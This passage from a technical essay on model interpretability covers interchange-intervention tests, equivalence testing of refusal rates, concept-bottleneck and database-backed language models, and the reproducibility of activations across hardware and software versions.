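2. Work out what the procedure predicts if $S$ comes from the source and everything else from the base. Here $S$ is $4 + 5 = 9$ and $c$ is 3, so the output should be 12.
3. Run the network on the source and record the part of the activation that supposedly holds $S$.
4. Run the network on the base, stop at the same layer, and replace that part with the recorded one. The activation changes from $(1, 2, 3)$ to $(4, 5, 3)$.
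5. Let the network finish. It outputs $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$, as predicted.
6. Repeat with many pairs and report how often the prediction is right.

In this network the prediction is right every time. A rival explanation, in which the network first computes $T = b + c$ along the direction $(0, 1, 1)$ and then adds $a$, does just as well. For the same pair of inputs it predicts $1 + 14 = 15$. The swap turns $(1, 2, 3)$ into $(1, 6.5, 7.5)$, and the output is 15. Yet the network computes neither explanation's partial sum before the end. Méloux and colleagues examine this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) and find that several explanations can fit one network. A perfect score therefore shows that an explanation is compatible with the network's behaviour under the swaps tried, but not that it is the only one.

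The problem becomes far worse if the part to be swapped can be any function of the activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. Suppose someone claims that the adding network first computes $P = ab$ and then outputs $P/b + b + c$. For the same pair, $P$ from the source is 20, so the claim predicts $20/2 + 2 + 3 = 15$. An unrestricted map can read $a$ and $b$ from the activation, compute $P$, replace it with 20, and convert it back by setting $a = 20/2 = 10$. The network then adds $10 + 2 + 3 = 15$, so the false claim passes (as long as $b$ isn't zero), even though the map did all the multiplying and dividing.

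Requiring the map to be linear rules out this trick, since no linear function of the activation equals $ab$. But linearity is an assumption about how networks store information, and the test can't confirm it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be without that assumption. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes complaints that linear maps are too permissive and others that they are too restrictive. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store them nonlinearly. According to the paper, no causal variable in a pretrained language model was known to have a nonlinear representation, although some need more than one dimension.

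A concept store has an advantage here, because its vectors are already fixed before the test begins. If an entry has read direction $r$ and write direction $v$, scaled so that $r \cdot v = 1$, the swap is

$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + \big(r\cdot x_{\text{source}} - r\cdot x_{\text{base}}\big)\,v .$$

The new activation has the source's reading for the concept, and nobody has trained a map to make the prediction succeed. For refusal, the base could be "How can I kill a Python process?" and the source "How do I best destroy my boss's car?" If the entry is right, the model will now decline the Python question, and the reverse swap will make it answer the car question. A harmless source in French makes a good control. Swapping its refusal reading into the Python question should change nothing, and a reply in French would mean that the entry also encodes language.

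The swap uses only strengths that occur naturally, so it is less likely than steering with a large multiple of the vector to push the model into a state it would never otherwise reach. To compare two model versions, one would run the same pairs through both, using each version's own vectors, and check whether the same swaps change the same answers. This test comes closest to Fodor and Lepore's example of the neurons that make an animal flee. However, it covers only the prompts tested, and a swap that changes no answers may mean the model has a second route to the same behaviour.

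### Deciding that a difference is small enough

Suppose an old model version refuses 25 of 50 borderline prompts and a new one refuses 32 of another 50. The difference is 14 percentage points, but a standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.16, so a report could truthfully state "no significant difference". The data are also compatible with a real difference of 30 points. The usual test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. With few prompts they seldom will, so testing fewer prompts makes it easier for two versions to pass as equivalent.

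An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two representations are equivalent. Before collecting data, the managers choose a margin, the largest difference they would accept. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and it supports equivalence only if the data contradict that assumption. It consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below minus the margin. If each has a 5% error rate, passing both is the same as having the whole 90% confidence interval inside the margin.

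For refusal rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, measured on separate sets of $n$ prompts, the interval extends on each side of the observed difference by

$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} .$$

With 1,000 prompts in each set and rates near 50%, the 90% confidence interval extends $1.645 \times 0.0224$, or about 3.7 points, on either side of the observed difference. If the margin is 3 points, the test can't pass even when the two observed rates are identical. The interval needs about 1,500 prompts per set to fit within the margin at all, and the test needs about 4,800 to have an 80% chance of passing when the versions really are the same.

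Giving both versions the same prompts is much more efficient. If the versions disagree on 10% of 1,000 prompts, half in each direction, the interval is about 1.6 points on each side, well inside the margin. The refusal rates are then equivalent even though 100 individual answers have changed. Anyone who needs the individual decisions to match, as well as the average, should set a separate limit on disagreements.

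A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 100,000 prompts per set and rates of 50.0% and 50.5%, the difference is significant under the usual test, and its 90% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9 points. The versions are still equivalent within the 3-point margin because the whole interval falls inside it.

Most tests of representations do not yet test for equivalence. Gröger and colleagues' calibration tests whether two models are more alike than expected by chance, and a weak relationship can easily pass given enough texts. Shi and colleagues come closer. They accept a pair of models if the difference stays within a tolerance chosen in advance, and they call agreement reliable only if most pairs from repeated training runs pass.

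Choosing the margin is the difficult part. Variation between seeds, which reflects how much models differ by chance, can be too loose a standard. The BERT experiment used it as the threshold, and a margin based on CKA would have accepted a layer with nearly 97% of its directions missing. A better margin is based on the harm a wrong entry would do. For rare and serious failures, a margin on the average is no use, and a limit on the failure rate makes more sense. Seeing no failures in 1,000 independent trials only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3%.

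Even if each version is equivalent to the one before it within a margin, the last may not be equivalent to the first. If each of nine updates raises the refusal rate by 2 points, every version passes a test with a 3-point margin against its predecessor, but the last differs from the first by 18 points. The managers should keep testing against a fixed reference version. They should also expect some entries to pass by mistake in a store with thousands of them, because an entry whose true difference is right at the margin has up to a 5% chance of passing.

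### What each kind of store needs

For a descriptive store, the main evidence is agreement between the two versions' readings. The managers can run both versions on the same texts, some where the concept matters and some ordinary, and apply an equivalence test to the difference in each entry's readings. Correlation isn't enough, because it ignores differences in scale. The managers also need labelled examples to check that the entry's name is right. CKA and neighbour overlap can help choose which layers to compare, but a high score on either doesn't show that any particular entry matches.

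For a writable store, evidence of equivalence must cover the effects of using its entries to change the network's behavior. Interchange interventions can test whether an entry changes the same answers in both versions, and steering tests should cover the strengths that people will use. Side effects, such as the loss of mathematical accuracy that O'Brien and colleagues saw when they steered refusal, need their own equivalence margins. Two versions could appear equivalent in a test limited to unsafe prompts even if only one of them had lost mathematical accuracy.

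Each entry in a required store has to pass the tests for a writable store, and the entries together have to support the model's later layers. A stitching test can check the second requirement by placing the store between the earlier and later layers. Because that test can't rule out another path to the output that bypasses the store, the managers would also have to delete entries and confirm that the corresponding abilities disappear, even when the model has had a chance to relearn them by another route.

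## Models trained to depend on an external store

If people delete an entry from a store that describes a trained model, the model can still use whatever its weights contain. Some developers have tried to avoid this by training a model to get certain information from the store instead. For concepts, they add a layer of named scores that predictions have to pass through, and for facts, they teach the model to look them up in a database.

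### Putting named concepts in the path

In the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, one network turns the input $x$ into scores $c = \phi(x)$ for a list of concepts chosen by people, and another predicts the answer $y = \psi(c)$ from those scores alone. For a bird classifier, the concepts might include wing colour and beak shape. If $\psi$ is linear, each concept adds a known amount to the answer, so anyone who corrects a wrong score can calculate how the answer will change. However, training needs concept labels for every example, and the model can use only the concepts on the list.

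Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, add a similar layer to an already trained model without using concept labels. They split the network between two layers. To get a vector for "politics", they run the earlier layers on the concept's name or description and scale the resulting activation to length 1. 100 such vectors form the rows of a matrix $M$, which converts an activation $l$ into 100 scores, $Ml$. The pseudo-inverse $M^{+}$ converts the scores back into an activation, $M^{+}Ml$. This loses some information, so a short training run adapts the later layers to the new activations. A user can edit the scores before they are converted back, for example by lowering the "politics" score in a model that assesses credit applications.

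The test model was a small sentence encoder with 384-dimensional activations, and the concepts came from Wikipedia's category graph. With one general-purpose concept layer, accuracy went from 91.6% to 91.8% on news topics, from 90.8% to 90.4% on Yelp reviews, and from 98.3% to 98.4% on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries. Between 94% and 99% of the individual answers stayed the same.

So 100 dimensions are enough for the later layers, at least for tasks with 2 to 14 possible answers. But the results are weak evidence that the names matter, because $M^{+}M$ depends only on the space that the 100 vectors span. Any other 100 vectors spanning that space, including meaningless mixtures of the originals, would give exactly the same model with different scores.

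### Leakage

A bottleneck can also fail when its concepts have labels, because a concept's numerical score can encode information that its label doesn't cover. Researchers call this leakage. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give the example of a "sports" score that also encodes gender.

Suppose the "sports" score runs from 0 to 1, and the model gives 0.90 to reports on men's matches and 0.99 to reports on women's. Anyone reading either score would take it to mean "sports". But a later layer can compute $100 \times (\text{score} - 0.945)$, which is −4.5 for the men's matches and +4.5 for the women's, and use the result as the logit for "she" over "he". The probability of "she" is then about 1% for the men's matches and 99% for the women's. Someone who raised the score from 0.90 to 0.99 to make the text slightly more about sports would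 also change its pronouns from "he" to "she".

Training can favour this arrangement. The lower score adds about 0.10 to the concept loss on the men's matches, but if the model would otherwise have to guess the pronoun, the leak cuts the prediction loss by about 0.68 on every match. Leaking therefore lowers the total loss unless the concept loss has a much larger weight. To prevent this, Koh and colleagues trained the two networks separately and gave the second one the true labels, which are all 0 or 1 and so cannot carry a hidden signal.

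### Guide Labs' language model

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has put a concept layer into Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that fills in masked tokens block by block. To make the list of concepts, the company first had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then clustered and merged the 14 million distinct tags into 33,732 labels. A smaller model then applied these labels to the whole training corpus. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well various names fitted each concept's typical words. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written and 2.72 for names of similar concepts. The list reflects the corpus, so 38% of the labels concern science and only eight labels concern alignment.

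The concept module sits after the last transformer layer and splits the activation $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon .$$

The first, $\hat k$, is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by its score. The second, $\hat u$, is the same for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model finds during training, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, the logit for a token $y$ with output vector $W_y$ splits in the same way:

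$$\ell_y = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y .$$

This split is exact, as Madsen and colleagues emphasise, but only because they define $\varepsilon$ as $h - \hat k - \hat u$. The parts would add up to $h$ even if the concept vectors were random. Unless someone edits a concept, the finished model's output layer receives the same activation as it would without the module. Any reliance on concepts has to come from training, which randomly drops $\varepsilon$ and optimises the unnamed concepts to reconstruct whatever the named ones miss.

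The remainder is a side channel that lets information reach the output without passing through any concept. Removing it would have forced all information through the concept bottleneck, but the team kept it because capability fell too much in a smaller trial without it.

To measure how much of each logit bypasses the concepts, Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute sizes of its three contributions and calculate the concepts' share. For Steerling-8B, the share is 0.876. That figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so the named concepts' share alone could be much lower. Using absolute values can also overstate the concepts' effect on the logit. If the named concepts contribute +10, the unnamed ones −9 and the remainder +1, the concepts' share is 19/20, or 95%, even though the remainder supplies half of the final logit of 2.

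The team's defence against leakage is a partial version of the 2020 remedy. Early in training the module always uses the true labels in place of its own scores, and later it does so about half the time. For the rest, the prediction loss can still push extra information into the scores. The labels also apply to whole passages, and the concept loss checks only whether a concept appears at least once:

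$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t) .$$

Scores of 0.9 and 0.5 on two tokens give 0.95 in either order, so the order could encode extra information without changing the result. None of the paper's four interpretability measures tests for leakage directly. One checks only for linear overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but a named score can leak information without any such overlap. A direct test would be to predict an unlisted property, such as gender, from the concept scores and then from the true labels. If the scores predicted it better, they would contain leaked information.

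Editing had mixed results at the end of the main training run. To steer towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues add its vector to the activations at a series of layers, as others do with vectors extracted from ordinary models. On 72 random concepts, steering expressed the concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but the text was worse (0.97 against 1.59). For roughly a third of concepts, the module's own score stayed near zero however strongly the team steered. They blame the lack of steering during training, and added a steering phase to the next stage.

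The company's public claims go further than its paper. Adebayo's essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised in March 2026) calls the model "fully transparent by design". The paper, of which Adebayo is also an author, does not guarantee that people can understand the whole model. The essay also says that Guide Labs can trace which training documents "drove" an output. The paper's method finds documents that resemble the output, and the paper explicitly does not claim that they influenced it. The performance claims are closer. The essay calls Steerling-8B comparable to models trained on 1.5 to 7 times more data, while the paper puts it within about 10% of the average benchmark score of models that used 2 to 16 times more computation. The essay also reports that suppressing concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, but does not describe the test.

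### Looking facts up in a database

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues at Cornell University moved facts out of the model's weights and into a database. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes these models, which the group now calls "limited" memory language models, or LMLMs. They store each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birthplace, Ajaccio. A language model goes through the training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and inserts a lookup wherever such a fact comes up. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts.

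The important change is in the training loss. If $M$ is the set of positions that hold looked-up values, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) .$$

The model learns to write the query and to continue the text after the answer, but it isn't trained to predict the answer itself. When the model writes a query after training, the system finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value into the text.

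The model, which has 382 million parameters, scored 31.9% on FActScore, the share of claims in its generated biographies that a reference source supports. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0%, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 34.0%. The model performed about as well as the ordinary one on general language tasks. Retrieving whole articles and putting them before the prompt, a more familiar approach, did worse on biographies but much better at completing factual statements, scoring 75.8% against 58.7% in a comparison of models with 355 million parameters.

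Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, replaced the written query with a vector. When the model produces a special token, the system takes the last layer's activation at that point, $f$, and returns the stored text whose key vector is closest. To make this work, training pairs each fact with a question that it answers. It rewards the model for making $f_i$ more similar to the vector of its own question, $q_i$, than to those of the other questions in the batch:

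$$-\log \frac{\exp(f_i \cdot q_i / \tau)}{\sum_k \exp(f_i \cdot q_k / \tau)} ,$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply small differences count. The stored values can be any short piece of text, so the database can hold facts that don't fit the entity-and-relation format. It has 240 million items from Wikipedia, or 2.2 billion with educational web pages added.

On SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, Co-LMLM with 360 million parameters scored 21.2%. A rebuilt version of the 2025 design scored 5.6%, and an ordinary model of the same size scored 0.3%. A version of Co-LMLM trained on web text scored 21.7%, in line with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the benchmark is meant to test what models know without looking anything up. In an analysis of wrong answers about lesser-known entities, the system had usually retrieved the wrong item. The model also doesn't always consult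 the store when it should, and forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points.

Because Co-LMLM's queries are vectors, an auditor reading its log can see only the returned text and its source, whereas the older system's log also shows the query.

### What stays in the weights

Both groups switched the database off to see how much knowledge remained in the weights. PopQA contains questions about lesser-known entities, and T-REx tests whether the model can complete a factual statement.

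| Test and system | Ordinary model | Database on | Database off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore, LMLM (382M) | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| FActScore, Co-LMLM (360M) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |
| PopQA, Co-LMLM (360M) | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| T-REx, LMLM (382M) | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| T-REx, Co-LMLM (360M) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |

Both papers cite the drop from the second column of figures to the third, which shows how much the database helps. Comparing the models without their databases to ordinary models is a better test of whether facts have left the weights, and the results are mixed. On T-REx, the models without their databases complete only 59% to 74% as many statements as ordinary ones, so training did move some facts out. Some of the statements they still complete can be guessed from the wording, so they may not reflect stored facts. On biographies, the LMLM scores almost the same as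 an ordinary model and Co-LMLM scores higher, but FActScore measures precision, so vaguer biographies can score better. Models this small also store few obscure facts to begin with, so training has few to move out.

Feldman and colleagues switched the database off by blocking the token that starts a lookup. The model then has to write in a way it was never trained to, so its score may understate what the weights contain.

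The forgetting results look stronger. Both papers use TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. To make the LMLM forget 5% of the material, Zhao and colleagues deleted the corresponding database entries without further training. This did not reduce its other abilities, whereas NPO, a leading method that retrains the weights, did. The LMLM also passed the benchmark's test of forgetting, which compares the model with one that never saw the deleted material and requires a p-value above 0.05. This is again the "no significant difference" standard, so passing doesn't establish that the models are equivalent. Zhao and colleagues' training curves are better evidence. An ordinary model quickly learned to predict the invented facts, while the LMLM's error on them stayed high throughout.

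These facts were invented, so they could not have appeared anywhere else in the model's training data. A real fact may also appear in sentences that the annotating model missed, and training on those sentences stores the fact in the weights, where it would remain after the database entry was deleted. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights. Before claiming that a model has forgotten a fact, its developers should ask about it in several ways with the database off, and compare the answers with those of a model that was never trained on the fact.

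### Memories that add up item by item

Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *TANSAR*, use a store in which each item's effect is a separate term in a sum. Item $u$ has a key $k_u$ of length 1, a value $v_u$ and a strength $\beta_u$. The memory is a single matrix, and a query $s$ reads from all the items at once:

$$C = \sum_u \beta_u k_u v_u^{\top}, \qquad C^{\top}s = \sum_u \beta_u (s \cdot k_u)\, v_u .$$

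Subtracting an item's term deletes it from the memory. Suppose two items have strength 1 and keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. A query with the first key returns $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$, which is the right value plus interference from the second item. After the second item is deleted, the same query returns exactly $v_1$. In general, deleting item $m$ changes the reading at key $k_j$ by $-\beta_m (k_j \cdot k_m)\,v_m$, so readings at similar keys change most. In tests on artificial keys, the typical reading changed by 1% to 2% and that of the most similar item by 8% to 18%, but every remaining key still led to the right value. Subtracting the term is not enough in memories that turn similarities into weights adding up to 1, because removing one item changes the weights of all the others.

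The sum becomes noisier as the memory fills. Abdulla and colleagues prove that, with equal strengths and perpendicular values of length 1, average squared interference can stay below $\varepsilon^2$ only if the memory holds at most $d(1 + \varepsilon^2)$ items, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in each key. For 1,024 dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the limit is 1,280 items. The right value remained the closest match well beyond this limit, but a store of millions of facts would need many such matrices or another design.

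TANSAR adds the memory to an already trained language model, whose weights stay fixed. It first discards chains of facts that break a stored rule, including any that use a fact marked as out of date. This cut contradictory answers to multi-step questions from 25.1% to 0.5%. It then reads out only the items on a chosen chain and adds the result to the residual stream. Each item's contribution to the added vector is exact, but the later layers can transform that vector in any way. The language model can also answer without the store. It falls back on its weights when no stored item fits a question, or when someone deletes a stored edit, such as one that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

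### When the reader keeps learning

Co-LMLM's keys come from the model's own activations, so fine-tuning the model can mean that the stored item closest to a query is no longer the right one. Upgrading a vector database's encoder only for queries can cause the same problem. Feldman and colleagues list adapting the database to a fine-tuned model as an open problem.

*The Coordinate System Problem in Persistent Structural Memory for Neural Architectures* (Basu, 2026) describes a network that sorts its input into internal slots and keeps a table of which routes between slots have led to correct predictions. Basu reset all the weights, kept the table, and trained the network on a new task. The old table did not help, because the retrained network had learned to use its slots differently. Attempts to match the slots of separately trained networks did hardly better than chance (3.5% against 3.1%).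 Basu concluded that a lasting memory needs coordinates that are fixed before anything is stored in it.

When Basu fixed the coordinates with random functions chosen in advance, the table still gave no significant advantage across 10 runs, so stable coordinates were not enough. The experiment concerns routing habits, and a full reset is much harsher than fine-tuning, so it provides little evidence about how fast a stored concept vector would decay. It does illustrate why the other systems keep some part fixed. Bidusa and Markovitch freeze the layers that produce their concept vectors, and TANSAR freezes the whole language model. The original LMLM matches its written queries with a separate text encoder, so further training of the language model leaves the keys valid. After further training, Co-LMLM's managers would have to run the updated model over the whole corpus again to rebuild the keys.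 Steerling-8B's concept vectors are weights, so any copies in an external store would go out of date as soon as training resumed.

### Why facts are easier to move than concepts

The database models come closer to requiring their store than the concept models do, though the comparison is rough because the systems differ in size and their developers measured different things. A fact such as Napoleon's birthplace matters at a few points in a text and is a short string that the system can paste in, so developers can exclude exactly those tokens from the loss during training. They can't single out tokens this way for French or caution, which affect word choice, grammar and what the model does across whole replies. Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave general knowledge of this kind in the weights because it applies in many contexts.

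The position of Steerling-8B's concept module reflects the same difficulty. The module comes after all the transformer layers, so editing a score changes which words the model is likely to produce but not the earlier computation. With an earlier bottleneck, edits could affect more of the computation, but the bottleneck would also have to carry everything the later layers need. Bidusa and Markovitch managed this for sorting short texts into a few classes. For open-ended writing, Guide Labs still needed the side channel, even with the module after the last layer.

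A fact can be changed separately only to the extent that nothing else depends on it. If someone changes the Eiffel Tower's city to Rome in an LMLM's database, a lookup of its country will still return France until someone changes that entry too. The model's essays about Paris may also still mention the tower, because the model learned that association from ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing their system on benchmarks for edited facts, but the experiments they describe cover deletion, which is easier because it adds no new fact that the others must be consistent with.

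## What another party would need to reproduce and govern a store

When a developer says that a store still describes its updated model, other people need a way to check, and what they need depends on what they want to reproduce. Someone who loads the refusal entry and gets the published reading has confirmed that the files work, but not that the entry describes the model correctly.

### Three standards of reproducibility

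*Identical numbers* means that another party gets the same readings when they run the same files on the same text. For the refusal entry, they need the Gemma weights, the vector $r$ and the exact prompt. A false description does not make an entry less likely to pass this test.

*Matching entries* means that a fresh extraction produces the same entry, within a stated tolerance. To check this, the other party follows the recipe with 64 new prompts, or retrains the SAE from a new seed, and compares the new vectors with the stored ones. Many SAE features failed this test in the experiments with repeated seeds.

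*Matching conclusions* means that a different team, using its own corpus or method, reaches the same view of what the model has learned, even if its vectors differ. Joad and colleagues' 11 refusal directions are clearly different, yet adding any of them raised refusal rates. Two teams that had each found a different one would still agree that something in the activations drives refusals. But two teams that both contrast harmful prompts with benign ones may get nearly the same vector and make the same mistake about what it measures.

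When another party reproduces a descriptive store, the numbers need to match only within a tolerance, because an auditor would draw the same conclusion from a reading of 41.7 as from one of 41.6. The reproduction also has to reach the same conclusions about what the model has learned. The managers of a writable store have to keep the exact vectors and strengths, because the tests of side effects apply only to those. If a new extraction gives a slightly different vector, they have to rerun the steering tests before anyone uses it.

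Identical numbers matter most for a required store. The model's later layers learned to work with particular entries, so a newly extracted dictionary could be just as accurate and still not work with those layers. Reproducing such a store from scratch would mean training the model again.

### What to record

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) is a good example of a full record. It describes taking activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B on a public text collection, cutting documents off at 1,024 tokens, putting a start token before each one and excluding that token's activation. It also gives the numerical precision (16-bit), the batch size (4) and the versions of Python and four libraries. But it lists one version of the SAE library with the training settings and another with the reference environment, so a replicator would want to know which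 stage used which.

A store's record should contain at least the following.

| Record | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| Hash of the weight files | A model's name can stay the same when its weights change |
| Hashes of the tokenizer and chat template, and the final token numbers | The same text can reach the model as different tokens |
| Layer, place within the layer, token position | "Layer 20" is ambiguous unless the record says where counting starts |
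| Normalisation and excluded tokens | A scale factor changes every reading, and a few huge activations can dominate an average |
| Corpus, with its version and the passages used | Features and mean differences both depend on the text |
| Extraction code and library versions | Two tools can return different activations for the same layer |
| Seeds | They decide which dictionary SAE training reaches |
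| Precision, GPU type and batch size | They change how the hardware rounds |
| Description prompt, the model that wrote the description, and the examples it saw | Another describer may write something else |
| Test sets and all results, including failures | Later versions need something to compare with |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. With SHA-256, the usual method, changing a single byte of the file produces an unrelated hash. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash, so the record should include the format.

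Google's newest SAE collection numbers layers from 0 and Qwen's numbers them from 1, so "layer 20" is the 21st block in Google's collection and the 20th in Qwen's.

Chat templates can make results just as hard to reproduce. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, noticed that the Llama 3.2 template inserts a date into the system prompt. When their test runs spanned two calendar days, up to 37.6% of outputs differed between GPUs that otherwise agreed completely. An entry that reads the model at a template token, as the refusal entry does, should therefore include the exact token IDs as well as the prompt text.

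Extraction code needs a version number because it can be wrong. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes a tool for reading and editing activations at 34 standard places in a model. Lin's team checked the tool's outputs against those of other tools on more than 50 models and found several errors in the other tools' outputs. A vector extracted with a faulty version might reproduce perfectly for everyone whose code has the same fault.

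### Why the same weights can give different activations

Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Every coordinate of an activation comes from sums of thousands of terms, and the common 16-bit format BF16 keeps only two or three significant digits.

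Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that a language model's outputs vary mostly because of changes in the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. For speed, the server's kernels (small programs that each run one operation on the GPU) split their sums differently for different batch sizes, so a user's result depends on how many other people are using the server at the time. A popular explanation is that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the paper argues that this is mostly wrong for language models, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gives exactly the same bits.

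Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". All 1,000 were the same when the lab used kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size. These kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a widely used serving program. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text the fast way, replays it under fixed conditions and corrects any mismatches.

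Fixed batches don't help when two parties own different GPUs, because each type of GPU uses its own kernels. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on three types of Nvidia GPU. In BF16, the output text differed between at least two of the GPU types on 31% to 100% of test problems, depending on the model and benchmark.

Their explanation gives a useful formula. Let $g$ be the gap between the two highest logits at some position, and $\Delta$ the change in that gap when the model moves to another GPU. The chosen token flips if the change goes against the leader and is larger than $g$. For small $x$, the share of positions with a gap below $x$ is about $\rho x$, with $\rho$ between 0.06 and 0.17. The chance of at least one flip in $L$ tokens is then roughly

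$$1 - \big(1 - \tfrac12\rho\,|\Delta|\big)^L .$$

The median change in BF16 was 0.063, for which the formula gives 79% with $\rho = 0.1$ and an answer of 500 tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes doing the arithmetic in 32 bits, which cut the median change to 0.000036 or less and so lowers the formula's result to 0.09% or less. More precision makes flips proportionally rarer, but only exact agreement eliminates them.

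Cooper and colleagues therefore wrote kernels that add numbers in a fixed order. With these kernels, the linear layers gave identical bits on all three GPUs when given identical inputs, and only one problem in one of the 12 test settings still gave a different result. They traced the difference to the attention step in the model's first layer, which they had not rewritten and which differed on the H100 by about 0.00000006.

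Two machines can produce the same text even when their activations differ. Even with the new kernels, the gap between the top two logits matched exactly at only 9.6% of positions when one of the GPUs was an H100, although the text almost always agreed. For a vector like $r$, differences this small hardly matter, because the reading changes by a similarly small amount. SAE features are more sensitive because they have thresholds. In the toy SAE, where the threshold was 0.2, a strength of 0.201 on one machine counts as 0.201, while 0.199 on another counts as 0.

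The bigger risk is in refusal tests, steering tests and machine-written descriptions, which depend on generated text, because one different token can change everything after it. The managers should save the generated texts so that other people can score the same ones. They can also save the activations for a few hundred fixed texts, repeat the run on every type of hardware they accept, and use the spread in activations across runs as the tolerance.

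### What public collections publish

Google's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) and Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) are two of the largest public collections of SAEs. The table compares the papers describing them with one entry from Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse features from many collections. The entry is for a Gemma 2 feature described as references to training datasets.

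| Item | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope | Neuronpedia entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Named, no hash | Named, no hash | Named, no hash |
| Place in the model | Three places in every layer | Residual stream, every layer | Exact hook name and layer |
| Normalisation | One scale factor, later folded into the SAE | Drops extremely large activations, no cutoff given | Not shown |
| Training text | Same distribution as Gemma 3's own training text | In-house training data | Lists a public dataset |
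| Seeds | Extra seeds for one setting at selected layers | Not stated | Not shown |
| Precision | Not stated | Not stated | 32-bit |
| Description | Explains the scoring method | Explains the general method | Method and model named, no score |
| Reconstruction tests | Splice loss and unexplained variance | Not in the training section | Not shown |

Anyone can download these SAEs and get nearly the same readings as their makers, so the collections do well by the standard of identical numbers. Nobody outside the two companies can repeat the extraction, because the training text isn't public. Google DeepMind links to a tutorial on training this type of SAE, but an outsider would have to use other text, so agreement would be evidence of matching conclusions, not identical numbers. For the chat versions of Gemma Scope 2, the user prompts came from public datasets but Gemma models wrote the replies,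 so an outsider would also need the saved replies to rebuild that corpus exactly.

The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 are valuable, since they let outsiders measure which features reappear without paying for the training.

A written name is an unreliable way to identify the model a store came from. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the page for one part of the collection, says that its SAEs come from the 4-billion-parameter chat model, but an example a few lines later attributes them to the 270-million-parameter base model. This is almost certainly a copying mistake, and a hash of the model's weights would let a reader confirm the right model in seconds.

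The Neuronpedia entry is similarly ambiguous. It lists the architecture as JumpReLU but the activation function as ReLU, which has no threshold. In the toy SAE's second example, feature 2 had a dot product of 0.1, which JumpReLU sets to 0 and plain ReLU leaves unchanged. Records also vary between collections. An entry for a Llama feature shows only the text behind its examples and the message "No Configuration Found".

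Neuronpedia's strength is that other people can copy it. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) announced the release of its code and more than 4 terabytes of data, including over 50 million explanations. A store released this way could continue elsewhere even if its website closed.

### Working through one update

Suppose a developer is about to replace version 1 of a model with version 2, and the store has entries for French, refusal and citations of US Supreme Court cases. The thresholds and results below are illustrative.

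The managers save a frozen, numbered copy of the store, along with the hashes of both sets of weights and the test texts as token IDs. They also write down the pass marks before anyone has seen version 2's results, because someone who set them afterwards could choose marks that the new model passes.

To measure the noise, they run version 1 twice, with different batch sizes and on each type of GPU they accept. If the refusal reading varies by 0.3 between these runs, they can't distinguish a change of 0.2 in version 2 from noise.

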